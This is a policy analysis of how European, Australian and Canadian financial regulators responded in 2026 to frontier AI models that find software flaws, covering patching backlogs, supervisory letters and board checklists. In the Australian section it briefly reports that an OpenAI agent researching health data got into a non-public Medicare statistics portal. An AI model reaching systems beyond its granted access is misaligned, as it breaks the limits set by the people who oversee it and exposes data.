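A bank in this position has to choose between leaving known flaws unpatched and installing patches with less testing, which risks outages. Fixing only the most severe flaws doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The ESRB sees a similar dilemma once an intruder is inside the bank's systems. The bank can let automated defences shut systems down at once, which may interrupt its services, or it can investigate first and give the intruder more time.

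The ESRB argues that the financial system as a whole has coped with cyber attacks because they rarely succeed or overlap, and because coordinated attacks are expensive. If AI models make attacks cheap, many banks could suffer unrelated attacks in the same period, and the combined damage could exceed what the system can absorb. An attack through a shared supplier could have the same effect more quickly.

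The ESRB describes three imbalances that would make these risks worse. The first is between countries, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China and could lose permission to serve Europe. This happened briefly in June, when an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its latest models. The second is between attackers and defenders. A criminal can use a new model immediately, while a bank has to keep its services running, wait for its suppliers and protect old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. The third is between rich and poor institutions, which matters to all of them because an attack on the weakest firm can spread to others.

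The ESRB acknowledges in a footnote to its accompanying report that regulatory rules on testing and approving software changes keep systems stable but may also slow a bank's defences.

The argument about patching is the strongest part of the warning. It holds even if no criminal obtains a frontier model, because the flood of patches comes from defenders using the models to find flaws. The argument about simultaneous attacks depends on attackers getting comparable models. The ESRB thinks they eventually will, through leaks, theft, their own development or open access, but gives no date. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail frontier models by 4 to 7 months makes this plausible, though it doesn't show that criminals could use such models to attack many banks at once.

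The ESRB also wrote that there is "no fully effective mitigation framework" if failures happen simultaneously. Few financial risks have a fully effective remedy, so it would be more useful to know how much the existing measures reduce the damage.

#### The scenarios

In the mildest of the three hypothetical scenarios in the ESRB's report, criminal groups use frontier models to steal from smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies, without causing a general crisis. Most banks suffer only minor losses, and the authorities have to wind up or restructure just one. Several cryptocurrency companies lose large amounts of data, and some go bankrupt as a result. Criminals also sell what they claim are frontier models on illicit markets, and nobody can tell whether the models are genuine.

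The harsher scenarios involve espionage by states and coordinated attacks on payments, clearing and settlement, with misinformation adding to the panic.

### How the ESRB arrived at "severe"

At its June meeting, the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to Infobae's *El supervisor macroprudencial de la UE eleva a "grave" el riesgo cibernético* (2026). The ESRB assesses risks quarterly, so the lower rating presumably dates from March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) reports that, even after severe disruption from war in the Middle East, officials thought macro-financial risks had abated, so the higher cyber rating did not simply reflect greater pessimism about all risks.

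The rating expresses officials' judgement, not a measured probability. The ESRB's report admitted that it had "limited data on the real-world application" of the models, though it found the available evidence "broadly consistent and corroborative". In its view, that evidence showed that the models could find many flaws, a significant proportion of them serious. The evidence contains much less information about successful attacks on banks.

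The report's main independent measurement comes from AISI, a British laboratory, which tested models on a simulated attack against an undefended network. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, and Mythos Preview could sometimes finish it. The EU relied on AISI for this evidence when euro area banks had no access to Mythos Preview.

The ESRB's warning describes the models' capabilities with more certainty than its report does. The report says the models are "reportedly" able to do many of these things. It also explains that a "fully automated" attack means people can build the model into a process that then runs without them, not that the model handles every stage autonomously. The warning omits this explanation and describes the models as capable of "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". An official who reads only the six-page warning will come away with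 a stronger impression of the models' capabilities than the evidence supported in June.

The ESRB also wrote in its report that attackers would have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, whereas the Bank of England thought in July that either side could gain the advantage. The ESRB had good reasons to expect defenders to be slower, but no data on how much slower.

The ESRB observes that developers trained these models to write good code, and that the models' ability to attack code was a side effect. It reasons that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could do better, which suggests that the risk could grow quickly. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to prepare for models more capable than those available in June.

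### A patching backlog in numbers

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank receives 120 critical patches a month but can test only 100. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If the bank tests patches in order of arrival, one that arrives at that point waits 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4 months, or about ten weeks, before testing begins, whereas attackers may need only hours to exploit the flaw, according to the ESRB.

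If only 95 patches arrived each month, the same bank would have no lasting backlog, but with about a quarter more, 120 a month, its backlog would grow indefinitely.

The table compares the bank's options from the first month. The last row assumes that 30 of the 120 patches are safe enough to need only a quarter of the usual testing, so the monthly work equals 90 + (30 × 0.25) = 97.5 full tests.

| Illustrative response | Monthly work, in full tests | Monthly capacity | Backlog after 12 months | Wait for a new patch by then |
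|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 100 | 240 | 2.4 months |
| Test 10% faster | 120 | 110 | 120 | 1.1 months |
| Test 20% faster | 120 | 120 | 0 | None |
| Test 30 low-risk patches lightly | 97.5 | 100 | 0 | None |

If the bank waits a year before making its testing 20% faster, the backlog stops growing but stays at 240 patches, and a new patch still waits two months. To clear the backlog within eight months, the bank would need to test 150 patches a month.

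With triage (sorting patches by urgency), the most dangerous flaws no longer wait, but the backlog still grows by 20 a month if the bank tests every patch as thoroughly as before. If the bank also spends less effort on low-risk patches, as in the last row, the backlog disappears. Both approaches depend on the bank ranking the flaws correctly, and it is easy to underrate minor flaws that attackers can combine.

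The bank may have more room for triage than the label "critical" would imply. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers gave high or critical ratings to only about half of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If the same were true of these 120 patches, the bank could fully test the 60 or so that need it and still have capacity for lighter tests on the rest.

The bank could instead install the extra 20 patches a month without testing them. If one in 200 untested patches caused a serious outage, the 240 installed each year would cause an average of 1.2 outages at this bank. If all 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly did the same, there would be about 132 outages a year, or more than two a week. Banks also use much of the same software, so a single faulty patch could hit several of them on the same day, and a decision that looks reasonable at each bank could become a problem for the whole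 system.

The calculation leaves out some things in the banks' favour. A bank can disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet while it tests the patch, or reverse a patch that causes trouble. The number of new patches may also fall once the models have found most of the old flaws. If it fell to 80 a month after the first year, the bank in the example would clear its backlog in another year without improving its testing. That would fit the ESRB's expectation of a dangerous transition followed by stronger defences.

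### The ECB's letter to chief executives

The ECB made its request in a letter from Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) was more restrained than the ESRB, which had called the models a "paradigm shift". She wrote that the models made existing risks arrive faster and on a larger scale, but did not create entirely new ones. She expected this change to last and did not tie it to any single model.

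Each bank had to assess how the threat affected it and draw up a plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. An annex listed six areas for the plan to cover.

| Area | Examples of what banks might do |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems (short term) | List all software, including open-source components; reduce and monitor whatever attackers can reach from the internet, and fix it first |
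| Patching (short term) | Prepare for larger and more frequent batches; set up rapid procedures for emergency changes and write them into suppliers' contracts |
| Detection (short term) | Watch access records and network traffic more closely for signs of intrusion |
| Management and suppliers (short term) | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient; find out how well suppliers could cope with faster patching |
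| Basic security and old systems (structural) | Assume that intruders will get in, and divide networks to contain them; replace unsupported technology or add protection around it |
| Recovery (structural) | Test backups; rehearse very fast attacks and failures of cloud services; share information with other banks |

The banks had to submit a plan, but Buch offered the individual measures only "for consideration". Each bank can therefore spend its money on fixing its own weaknesses, and the ECB's later judgement of each plan matters more than the list of measures.

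She was firmer about weaknesses that supervisors already knew of, telling banks to deal "without delay" with unresolved findings from inspections, targeted reviews and the ECB's 2024 test of how banks would recover from a cyber attack. That demand would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated all its claims. A company that a cyber attack could ruin is a riskier borrower than its accounts suggest, and she also suggested that banks consider whether their policies for new loans still reflected that risk.

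The plans went to joint supervisory teams, the groups of ECB and national officials who oversee each bank. Each team would discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. The ECB would also compare all the plans, look for common problems and share its conclusions with the banks.

#### How forceful the letter was

A Reuters report carried by CNA, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, described the ECB as more prescriptive than its peers. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called the European warning "sensible" the same day but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve called for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI, but her speech was mainly about how banks adopt the technology, so it is not a direct response to the ECB's letter.

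The ECB's request was only somewhat more forceful than the British and American advice. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that fell short, although it could use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it found gaps. Much of the advice is the same as in London and New York, and Buch's annex refers banks to the British joint statement and the CMORG guidance. The deadline did give the ECB a written plan from every large bank at the same time, which neither the British nor the American authorities had publicly requested.

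### What the banks had asked for

Working on plans for the ECB takes security specialists' time away from fixing flaws. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks, had made a similar point about existing supervision. It met ECB officials on 12 May, and they offered to consider temporary relief. Two weeks later AFME sent the ECB a list of requests.

| What AFME wanted | What Buch's letter gave the banks |
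|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT Risk Questionnaire | Deadline moved from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Possible changes, case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests under DORA | No mention |
| Let banks accept more downtime while they patch | No specific allowance; patching should be rapid and "risk-based" while keeping operations stable |
| Announce any relaxation privately | Relief announced in a public letter |
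| Limit requests for information to aggregate figures | A detailed plan required from each bank |

Buch also allowed for changes to the timetable for fixing old problems, especially where the fixes had little to do with the new priorities but would occupy a bank's technology risk staff. Overall, the banks got more time for some paperwork and may get individual concessions, but they also have a substantial new document to prepare.

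AFME's argument that specialists are scarce is a convincing reason to postpone a questionnaire, but a weaker reason to postpone threat-led penetration tests, which work much like CBEST in the UK. Postponing those tests would free up staff but remove some of the best evidence on whether official concern is justified, so the ECB was right not to promise a general delay.

The request about downtime deserved a clearer answer. If supervisors want faster patching, they should expect some planned interruptions and perhaps a few unplanned ones. Buch's wording leaves each bank to balance fast patching against downtime, without being sure how its supervisors will react if a hurried patch takes its payments offline. AFME wanted supervisors to tell firms about any leniency privately because it feared that a public announcement would undermine confidence. But outages that customers weren't warned about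 could undermine confidence too.

#### Who should learn about a flaw, and when

AFME also told the ECB that it wanted lawmakers to let banks patch a flaw before disclosing anything about it, "even to a regulator". The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires customers to be informed at the same time as the authorities, and AFME wanted lawmakers to reverse this.

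Telling the public about an unpatched flaw can help attackers, so AFME has a good case for more flexibility on public disclosure. Keeping regulators uninformed is harder to defend, because a supervisor that hears about a flaw from one bank can warn others that use the same software. If the first bank reported the flaw only after patching it, the others would be exposed for longer.

The banks have reason to worry about how safely authorities keep such information. AFME asked for greater assurance that the ECB's own systems were secure. The ECB then collected plans from all its large banks, and these plans would be valuable to an attacker if they described weaknesses in detail. Buch did not explain in her letter how the ECB would protect them, whereas American bank supervisors announced stricter handling of sensitive material nine days later.

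### DORA and the smaller lenders

DORA already requires financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, report serious incidents and supervise their suppliers. It doesn't refer to particular technologies, so authorities could apply it to frontier models without waiting for an amendment. Buch relied on it when she asked for the plans.

On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, gave much the same message to the rest of the financial sector. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (ESAs, 2026) groups its suggestions under prevention, detection and management of risk. The ESAs said their examples were illustrative and created no additional requirements.

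They were more specific than Buch about how to patch faster. They suggested that firms first automate patching for high-risk systems, deciding in advance which patches qualify, and then extend the process to backup systems. Firms would also need automated tests and a way to undo a patch that fails. In the example above, these measures would raise testing capacity and make mistakes less harmful.

The ESAs warned that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be neither proportionate nor efficient, since DORA lets firms take account of their size and risk. A small firm might start with login checks that require more than a password, while a large bank also uses software that detects unusual user behaviour. This approach is limited by the weakest-link problem the ESRB raised, because a small lender whose duties are light for good reasons may still be an easy way into the system.

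Buch's deadline didn't apply to smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) predicted that Germany's BaFin and other national supervisors would make comparable demands. Small banks would need help meeting them because defence has fixed costs. The ESRB proposed extending existing industry schemes so that institutions could share the work of using frontier models to defend themselves.

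In *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, used a 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to show what a bank needs when its systems fail. The bank is the world's largest by assets and had plenty of capital, but the attack still disrupted trades in US government bonds. Staff had to work around the failure by hand, and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. A small lender would probably have fewer people and less money to improvise with.

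#### Suppliers and models

A small bank can do little to make a large cloud company patch faster. DORA gives the ESAs direct oversight of technology suppliers they have designated as critical. The ESAs had already begun asking those suppliers how they were responding to frontier models, and planned to cover the threats from these models in their 2027 examinations. This oversight may do more for smaller lenders than another letter, because one improvement at a shared supplier can protect many banks, but it will take longer.

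On frontier model developers, the ESAs could only refer to the AI Act, which the European Commission is responsible for enforcing. The Commission had published its own action plan on cyber security and AI on 7 July.

Banks also have to understand the AI they use themselves. The ESRB warned that firms struggle to keep track of it because it appears in customer services, internal agents and suppliers' products. Nearly nine in ten large euro area banks already used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' report on a speech by Lagarde in late September, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

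### After 31 October

By early December, five weeks after the deadline, the ECB had apparently published no conclusions from the banks' plans. This is not very surprising, since little time had passed and Buch had promised to share the conclusions with the banks, not the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the plans led to faster patching or larger budgets, or whether some banks mostly described work they were already doing.

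Other evidence suggests that the banks had many weaknesses to address in their action plans. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on 20 November that the ECB's annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The Bank of England has not published this kind of finding about banks' actual defences. However, the ECB's finding doesn't assess the new plans, and a count of banks with deficiencies doesn't show how serious the deficiencies are. The same review found the banking sector resilient overall, according to *Sweden joins eurosystem platform as ECB embraces blockchain-backed securities* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

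The ECB's November report on financial stability also included a special feature on the subject, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026). Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, told a conference in Frankfurt on 16 November that AI could temporarily favour attackers, because financial firms face higher costs and more constraints when they use it for defence. 24 Chasa's *ЕЦБ предупреди, че изкуственият интелект увеличава риска от кибератаки срещу финансовия сектор* reports that he also pointed to banks' growing dependence on a small number of technology suppliers. His description of the advantage as temporary is in line with the ESRB's view in June, but it leaves open how long the difficult period will last.

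#### From a severe risk to the leading one

The ESRB met again on 26 November and described cyber risk as the most important systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to newmoney's *ESRB*. It had rated the risk "severe" in June, and there is no sign that it has since lowered that rating. The November description ranks cyber risk above other dangers, such as a fall in the shares of American technology companies, so it doesn't necessarily mean that officials think a cyber crisis has become more likely.

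Some of the supporting evidence had become more concrete. The ESRB referred to serious thefts through cyber attacks inside and outside the EU, although newmoney's account doesn't attribute them to frontier models. The ESRB also noted that services were frequently interrupted because banks had to install patches faster. It had predicted this trade-off in June, and it asked firms to invest in security without endangering their operations, but gave no simple way to do both.

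The ESRB added a newer concern about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. Frontier models are improving quickly at mathematics, so officials wanted the financial sector to prepare in case current methods become weaker. Buch had raised a similar problem in July, but she was concerned about quantum computers, and she promised banks a separate letter about it.

On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The banks' plans can do little about the poor patching, because a bank can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't produced. The ESAs are due to start covering the new threats in their examinations of critical suppliers in 2027, and these examinations could put pressure on some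 of the technology companies.

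## Australia: supervisory letters, industry roundtables and a board checklist

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), Australia's main financial supervisor, oversees banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds that together hold about A$9.8 trillion. It had already examined how some of the country's largest firms handled AI when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 30 April 2026 APRA published a letter to all the firms it supervises, which described the weaknesses it had found and included a warning that named Mythos. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms and oversees markets, sent its own letter eight days later.

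### The review of 11 firms

APRA had committed in its corporate plan to assessing AI risks, and it carried out the review in late 2025. Therese McCarthy Hockey, who signed the April letter, later said that APRA had chosen 11 firms to represent banking, insurance and pensions. It wanted to know how they used AI, who was responsible for it and how they managed the risks.

In the letter, APRA (2026) reported that boards were keen on AI's potential productivity gains, but that many directors lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers about its dangers. It said they relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors.

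The security findings were more specific. Firms had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents. AI-assisted programming produced code so fast that it strained the checks firms run before releasing software, and security tests had gaps in coverage. Some staff used AI tools their employer had not approved, and in many cases the firm relied on a written policy or on detecting their use afterwards instead of blocking the tools.

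APRA found that firms' patching timetables were "not consistently aligned to the accelerated threat environment". AI helped firms find flaws, but they struggled to fix them as quickly. APRA did not publish how many of the 11 firms had each weakness or how long they took to install a patch, so outsiders cannot compare their patching times with the 43-day median in Verizon's study.

### What APRA gained by starting with the firms

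McCarthy Hockey told firms to patch on time, close vulnerabilities and pay attention to basic security. APRA would take stronger supervisory action against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, and would pursue enforcement where appropriate. In the accompanying press release, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". It already had binding standards on information security (CPS 234) and operational risk (CPS 230).

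APRA's letter went out 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. If APRA had only begun examining firms in April, it would probably have had nothing to report for months. Instead, it could point to weaknesses its examiners had already found. These would matter even if Anthropic had exaggerated, because a bank that patches slowly is exposed to criminals with ordinary tools. Demands based on such findings also need less revision when somebody tests a new model than demands based on one model's abilities.

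American and European supervisors also had evidence of this kind. But the OCC published its findings on patching in a report that does not name Mythos Preview, and the ECB's figures on deficiencies came out months after it had asked banks for action plans.

However, APRA's baseline is weaker than it could have been. It lacks figures, so outsiders can't tell whether patching has improved since. The finding on patching also depends partly on an assumption about attackers, because a 30-day timetable is too slow only if an attacker is likely to need less time. Other findings are weaknesses whatever an attacker can do. For example, few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier. The sample also consisted of large firms, so it is weak evidence about small lenders.

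APRA could fix much of this by publishing how many days a group of firms typically takes to repair a critical flaw, then publishing the figure again a year later. It wouldn't have to name the firms.

### Two subjects in one letter

An obvious objection to the letter is that it mixes how firms govern their own AI with how they defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Only one of the four parts of the attachment for executives is about security. The others cover governance, suppliers and assurance. A board could follow all the advice in those three parts, such as keeping an inventory of AI tools and checking models for bias, and still leave an unpatched server exposed to the internet.

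APRA's threat of enforcement has the same ambiguity. APRA directed it at firms that fail to control "AI risks", and it is unclear whether these include a bank that uses hardly any AI but patches slowly. This may not matter much in practice, since APRA can act against such a bank under its information security standard.

The two subjects overlap. An attacker who hijacks a bank's AI agent gets whatever access the agent has. Code written by AI can contain flaws that an outsider's model then finds. A bank also needs good procedures for changing software, both to release that code safely and to install patches quickly. So APRA had reason to cover both subjects, but it should have separated them more clearly and told boards which to deal with first. It probably mixed them because it had designed the review to study firms' use of AI and added the warning about Mythos afterwards.

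### ASIC's letter of 8 May

ASIC's letter is much easier to act on. ASIC (2026) listed twelve steps for firms to take now, nearly all of them about defence. Most resemble the advice in New York and London, such as protecting the most important systems, reducing what attackers can reach from outside, reviewing who has access and rehearsing the response to an attack. Simone Constant, the commissioner who signed the letter, wrote that none of these expectations was new.

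She also asked firms to consider how several minor weaknesses could combine into a serious one, and what problems daily patching would cause for testing and approving important updates. She did not suggest how to solve those problems.

Constant wanted boards to see evidence that their defences work, such as test results, audit findings and independent checks, rather than rely only on assurances. This addresses APRA's finding about vendors' presentations well. *Australia regulator calls for urgent cybersecurity action to counter Mythos* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that she had also noticed wide variation in firms' preparedness.

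The letter and the press release contain the same twelve steps, but their tone is inconsistent. Constant wrote in the letter that ASIC was "not calling for panic or reactive overreach", while in the press release she said that "the clock is at a minute to midnight".

#### Making sure the board has read it

Constant ended by asking firms to "please ensure" that the letter went before their board and risk committees, but ASIC's press release said firms were required to do this. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, concludes that this turns a general warning into a documented obligation with an audit trail. Australian directors, and anyone who later sues, can look up exactly what the regulator wrote, whereas Bessent and Powell's April meeting with American bank chiefs left no official account of what the banks heard.

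ASIC also reminded firms of its case against FIIG Securities, in which a court ordered the company to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures. Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *The clock is at a minute to midnight*, note that the case rested on the general obligations of a licence holder. ASIC therefore doesn't need a rule about AI to punish poor security. According to ASIC, the court's standard is that a firm must be able to show that its defences work, and that those defences should suit the size and complexity of its business.

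### Asking large firms to help small ones

In June, McCarthy Hockey addressed the gap between large and small firms in a speech at an industry conference in Melbourne (reported in Suljanovic, 2026, *Fight fire with fire*). She acknowledged that the public had wondered whether Anthropic's claims were a hoax or "just great PR". APRA had not itself tested Mythos Preview, and she relied on the judgement of security agencies and on AISI's finding that the model could link minor flaws into a major breach.

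She assumed that the largest Australian organisations would get the most advanced models first and use them to scan their own systems. APRA expected them to share what they learned with other firms and suppliers, including vulnerabilities, the models' limitations and useful ways to use the models for defence. In her view the financial system is only as resilient as its weakest link, so a large bank that helps a small one also protects itself. The request was timely because the American export-control directive had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, and firms without access could still use what others had learned.

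*APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (Croft, 2026) calls this an instruction, which is a little strong for a speech. Commonwealth Bank, which has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Croft that it would share knowledge with smaller lenders, but did not specify what it would share or when.

Banks also have a legal reason for caution, because competitors that exchange commercially sensitive information or coordinate their decisions may break competition law. The competition regulator can grant exemptions, but firms have to apply for them. Applying may suit a standing arrangement between banks, but it would be a poor way to handle a newly found flaw that somebody might exploit within hours.

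### The roundtables

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine meetings with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. The organisations ranged from banks to mortgage brokers and included important suppliers that neither regulator supervises. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, supported the meetings, and the central bank, the Treasury and the competition regulator took part. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises what they heard.

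Many participants said that their boards began to take the threat seriously when Anthropic made its announcement. Whatever the company's motives, the publicity seems to have made boards more willing to listen to their security staff.

The obstacles they described were mostly practical:

- Old systems can contain flaws, and can also limit a firm's options for recovery.
- In a fast attack, staff may not have time to take a decision up to the board. Participants thought that confusion over who decides could do as much harm as a technical weakness.
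- Few firms had AI tools for defence that they could control, measure and use on a large scale. A badly managed tool can create new risks.
- Many firms depend on the same cloud companies, telecommunications networks, payment systems and open-source components.

Participants thought it most useful to settle difficult questions beforehand, such as who may shut down a service, which systems to restore first and what to tell customers. They also wanted to test whether they could switch to a fallback and then reconnect safely under time pressure. After the meetings, some of the better-prepared firms arranged practical workshops for others, so McCarthy Hockey's request had at least some effect.

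Firms gave these opinions in front of their regulators, which may have discouraged frank admissions. The paper contains no example of a measure stopping an attack, and no figures on patching or recovery times.

#### The board checklist

An appendix turns the discussion into questions for directors and pairs each topic with the evidence they should expect to see.

| Topic | What a board should ask | Evidence it should see |
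|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Have we already decided when to shut systems down, how to recover and what to announce? Have we tested those decisions under pressure? | Clear lines of authority; crisis exercises; signs that frontier AI has influenced spending or the risks the firm accepts |
| Basic security | Can we find, rank and fix critical flaws fast enough? Would our recovery plans work against a quicker attack? | Tested backups; strong access controls; proof that staff fix flaws within "acceptable timeframes" |
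| Shared suppliers | Who supports our critical operations, and what happens if a provider that many firms use fails? | Maps of dependencies; tested fallbacks; clear responsibilities |
| Cooperation | Do we contribute to work on shared risks? Are we handling legal and competition concerns in a way that still allows it? | Part in exercises, information sharing and joint plans |

The checklist's main strength is its evidence column, because a manager can't satisfy it with a confident presentation. The regulators also advise boards to treat as a priority gap any key decision they would be debating for the first time during an incident. But they do not define "acceptable timeframes", so a board can set a slow timetable and meet it. CISA's June directive, by contrast, gave American federal agencies a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws.

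When the regulators released the paper on 27 August, Constant said that attackers "are exploiting frontier AI models" to find and use flaws that might once have taken a team of professionals months to find. That claim goes further than most of the public evidence, and the joint press release from APRA (2026) gives no example. The checklist would be just as sensible without the claim.

### Supervision since August

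APRA's plans for the following year included checks on firms' AI governance and their compliance with the operational risk standard. According to GRC Report, APRA would also examine resilience to AI-enabled attacks and firms' dependence on the same technology suppliers. Cueto (2026), in *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*, reports that APRA also promised to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat by cutting duplicate reporting elsewhere. European banks had wanted something similar from the ECB.

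APRA's public judgements of the industry's preparedness appear to conflict. In its System Risk Outlook of 21 May, APRA (2026) called the financial system resilient and added that it does not pursue "safety at all costs". Its stress tests in 2024 and 2025 included a cyber incident at a critical supplier, and Insurance Business' *APRA flags rising AI and cyber risks* reports that the banks could absorb large losses and keep lending. A joint test with New Zealand included a cyber attack, an oil shock and a deep recession, and Martin (2026) reported in October that lending again continued, in *Banks hold up in first joint trans-Tasman stress test since 2017*. But in November APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said large institutions were not yet adequately prepared for the growing risks from AI, according to UA.News' *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests*.

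Both judgements can be right, because a bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to make payments for a week. The stress tests mainly show whether a bank has enough money to survive a shock, while Lonsdale was concerned with whether firms could restore their services quickly.

APRA also noted in November that large American technology companies had disclosed far more vulnerabilities since April. The increase supports the concern about patching more directly than the concern about attacks.

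The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, reached a similar view of the threat. It warned on 1 October that frontier models reduce the cost and expertise needed for sophisticated attacks on financial firms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). Firms at the roundtables had named old systems as an obstacle. CNA's *Australia's financial system faces rising risks from AI, central banker says* reports that Clare Noone, the bank's deputy head of financial stability, said on 30 November that the large programmes to replace banks' old technology are themselves a risk.

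In June, an OpenAI agent researching health data got into a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. UA.News reports that the government then announced mandatory safeguards for AI, stricter reporting and possible fines for technology companies. APRA and ASIC have so far directed their demands at financial firms rather than AI developers, and apparently neither had announced a penalty for poor defences against frontier AI by early December.

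In 2027 APRA will run its first stress test of disruption caused by AI. Recamara (2026) reports in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* that 80 of APRA's top 100 service providers are offshore. A realistic test would therefore have to include failures at companies that Australian regulators may have little power over.

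## Canada and Asia: early meetings, private warnings and public advisories

On 29 April 2026, the day before APRA published its letter to Australian firms, Canada's bank supervisor emailed its own warning about Mythos to the firms it oversees. The public learned of the email in July, after Reuters obtained a copy. By then, India's finance minister had called in the country's banks, and the Indian central bank had issued advisories.

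Both countries first acted within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, apparently without having tried the model. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), describes officials from outside the US seeking information at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in mid-April. They had little beyond Anthropic's own account and AISI's first test, and could not tell how much Mythos added to the cyber risks they had been warning about for years.

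### The Bank of Canada's meeting of 10 April

The Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group met on Friday 10 April, three days after Bessent and Powell met the American bank chiefs. The group is a standing partnership led by the Bank of Canada, the central bank. According to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026), its members include the six largest domestic banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange and the federal finance department. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, is also a member.

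Executives shared information and opinions about the new model at the meeting. A person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg it did not concern an active or imminent threat. The Bank of Canada confirmed the meeting on the record the following Monday, but the written statement quoted in *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026) mentioned only "cyber-related events". Neither report describes an instruction to the banks.

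Canada had an advantage over the United States because it did not have to choose participants in a hurry. The supervisor and the owner of the main stock exchange already belonged to the group, so the discussion could cover shared infrastructure as well as individual banks.

OSFI told Bloomberg that it had no short-term plans to change its guidelines. That was sensible, since it already had guidelines on cyber risk, suppliers and operational resilience, and there was little independent evidence about the model to base new ones on.

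#### Champagne's "unknown, unknown"

Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne sounded more alarmed. He told the BBC that officials knew where the Strait of Hormuz was and how large it was, but that Mythos was "the unknown, unknown". The strait, which carries much of the Gulf's oil, was on ministers' minds because of the war in the Middle East. MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's report, notes that some security experts questioned whether the concern was justified given that the wider industry had not tested the model.

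Champagne was right that officials could not list the systems at risk, because Anthropic was keeping almost all the flaws secret until someone fixed them. But a bank can test its backups or divide its network without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Officials' lack of information was a reason to find out more, but it was not evidence that the danger was large.

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was more careful. "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point," he told reporters on 17 April, according to CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026). He had spoken to Powell about the American approach. He also said that Mythos was not a one-off event, which GPT-5.5 soon confirmed, and that authorities needed a way to manage such models continually.

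### OSFI's email of 29 April

Peter Routledge, who heads OSFI, spoke publicly about Mythos on 28 April. Stockwatch's *FP says CIBC, rivals hear AI risks coming fast* (2026), a summary of a Financial Post report, quotes him saying the industry had to understand what was coming "because it's coming at us pretty fast". The next day OSFI emailed the chief technology officers, heads of information security and chief risk officers of banks and insurers.

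Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request. Its report, carried by GDN Online, quotes OSFI's warning that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The email introduced a bulletin of "sound practices" based on existing guidance. Officials blacked out other parts of the email before releasing it.

OSFI's website carries a bulletin that is probably the one in the email, since it bears the same month and uses similar wording. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests measures under four aims:

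- **Governance:** tell boards promptly how faster attacks could affect the firm's defences and recovery, and limit what AI systems may do by themselves.
- **Prevention:** test and install suppliers' patches faster, more often and in greater numbers. Where a firm can't patch at once, it can restrict access and divide its network.
- **Detection and response:** use AI to spot unusual behaviour and sort alerts, and test defences against AI-enabled attacks.
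- **Resilience:** simplify the approval of software changes, test backups under realistic conditions and watch whether suppliers can keep their services running while they patch.

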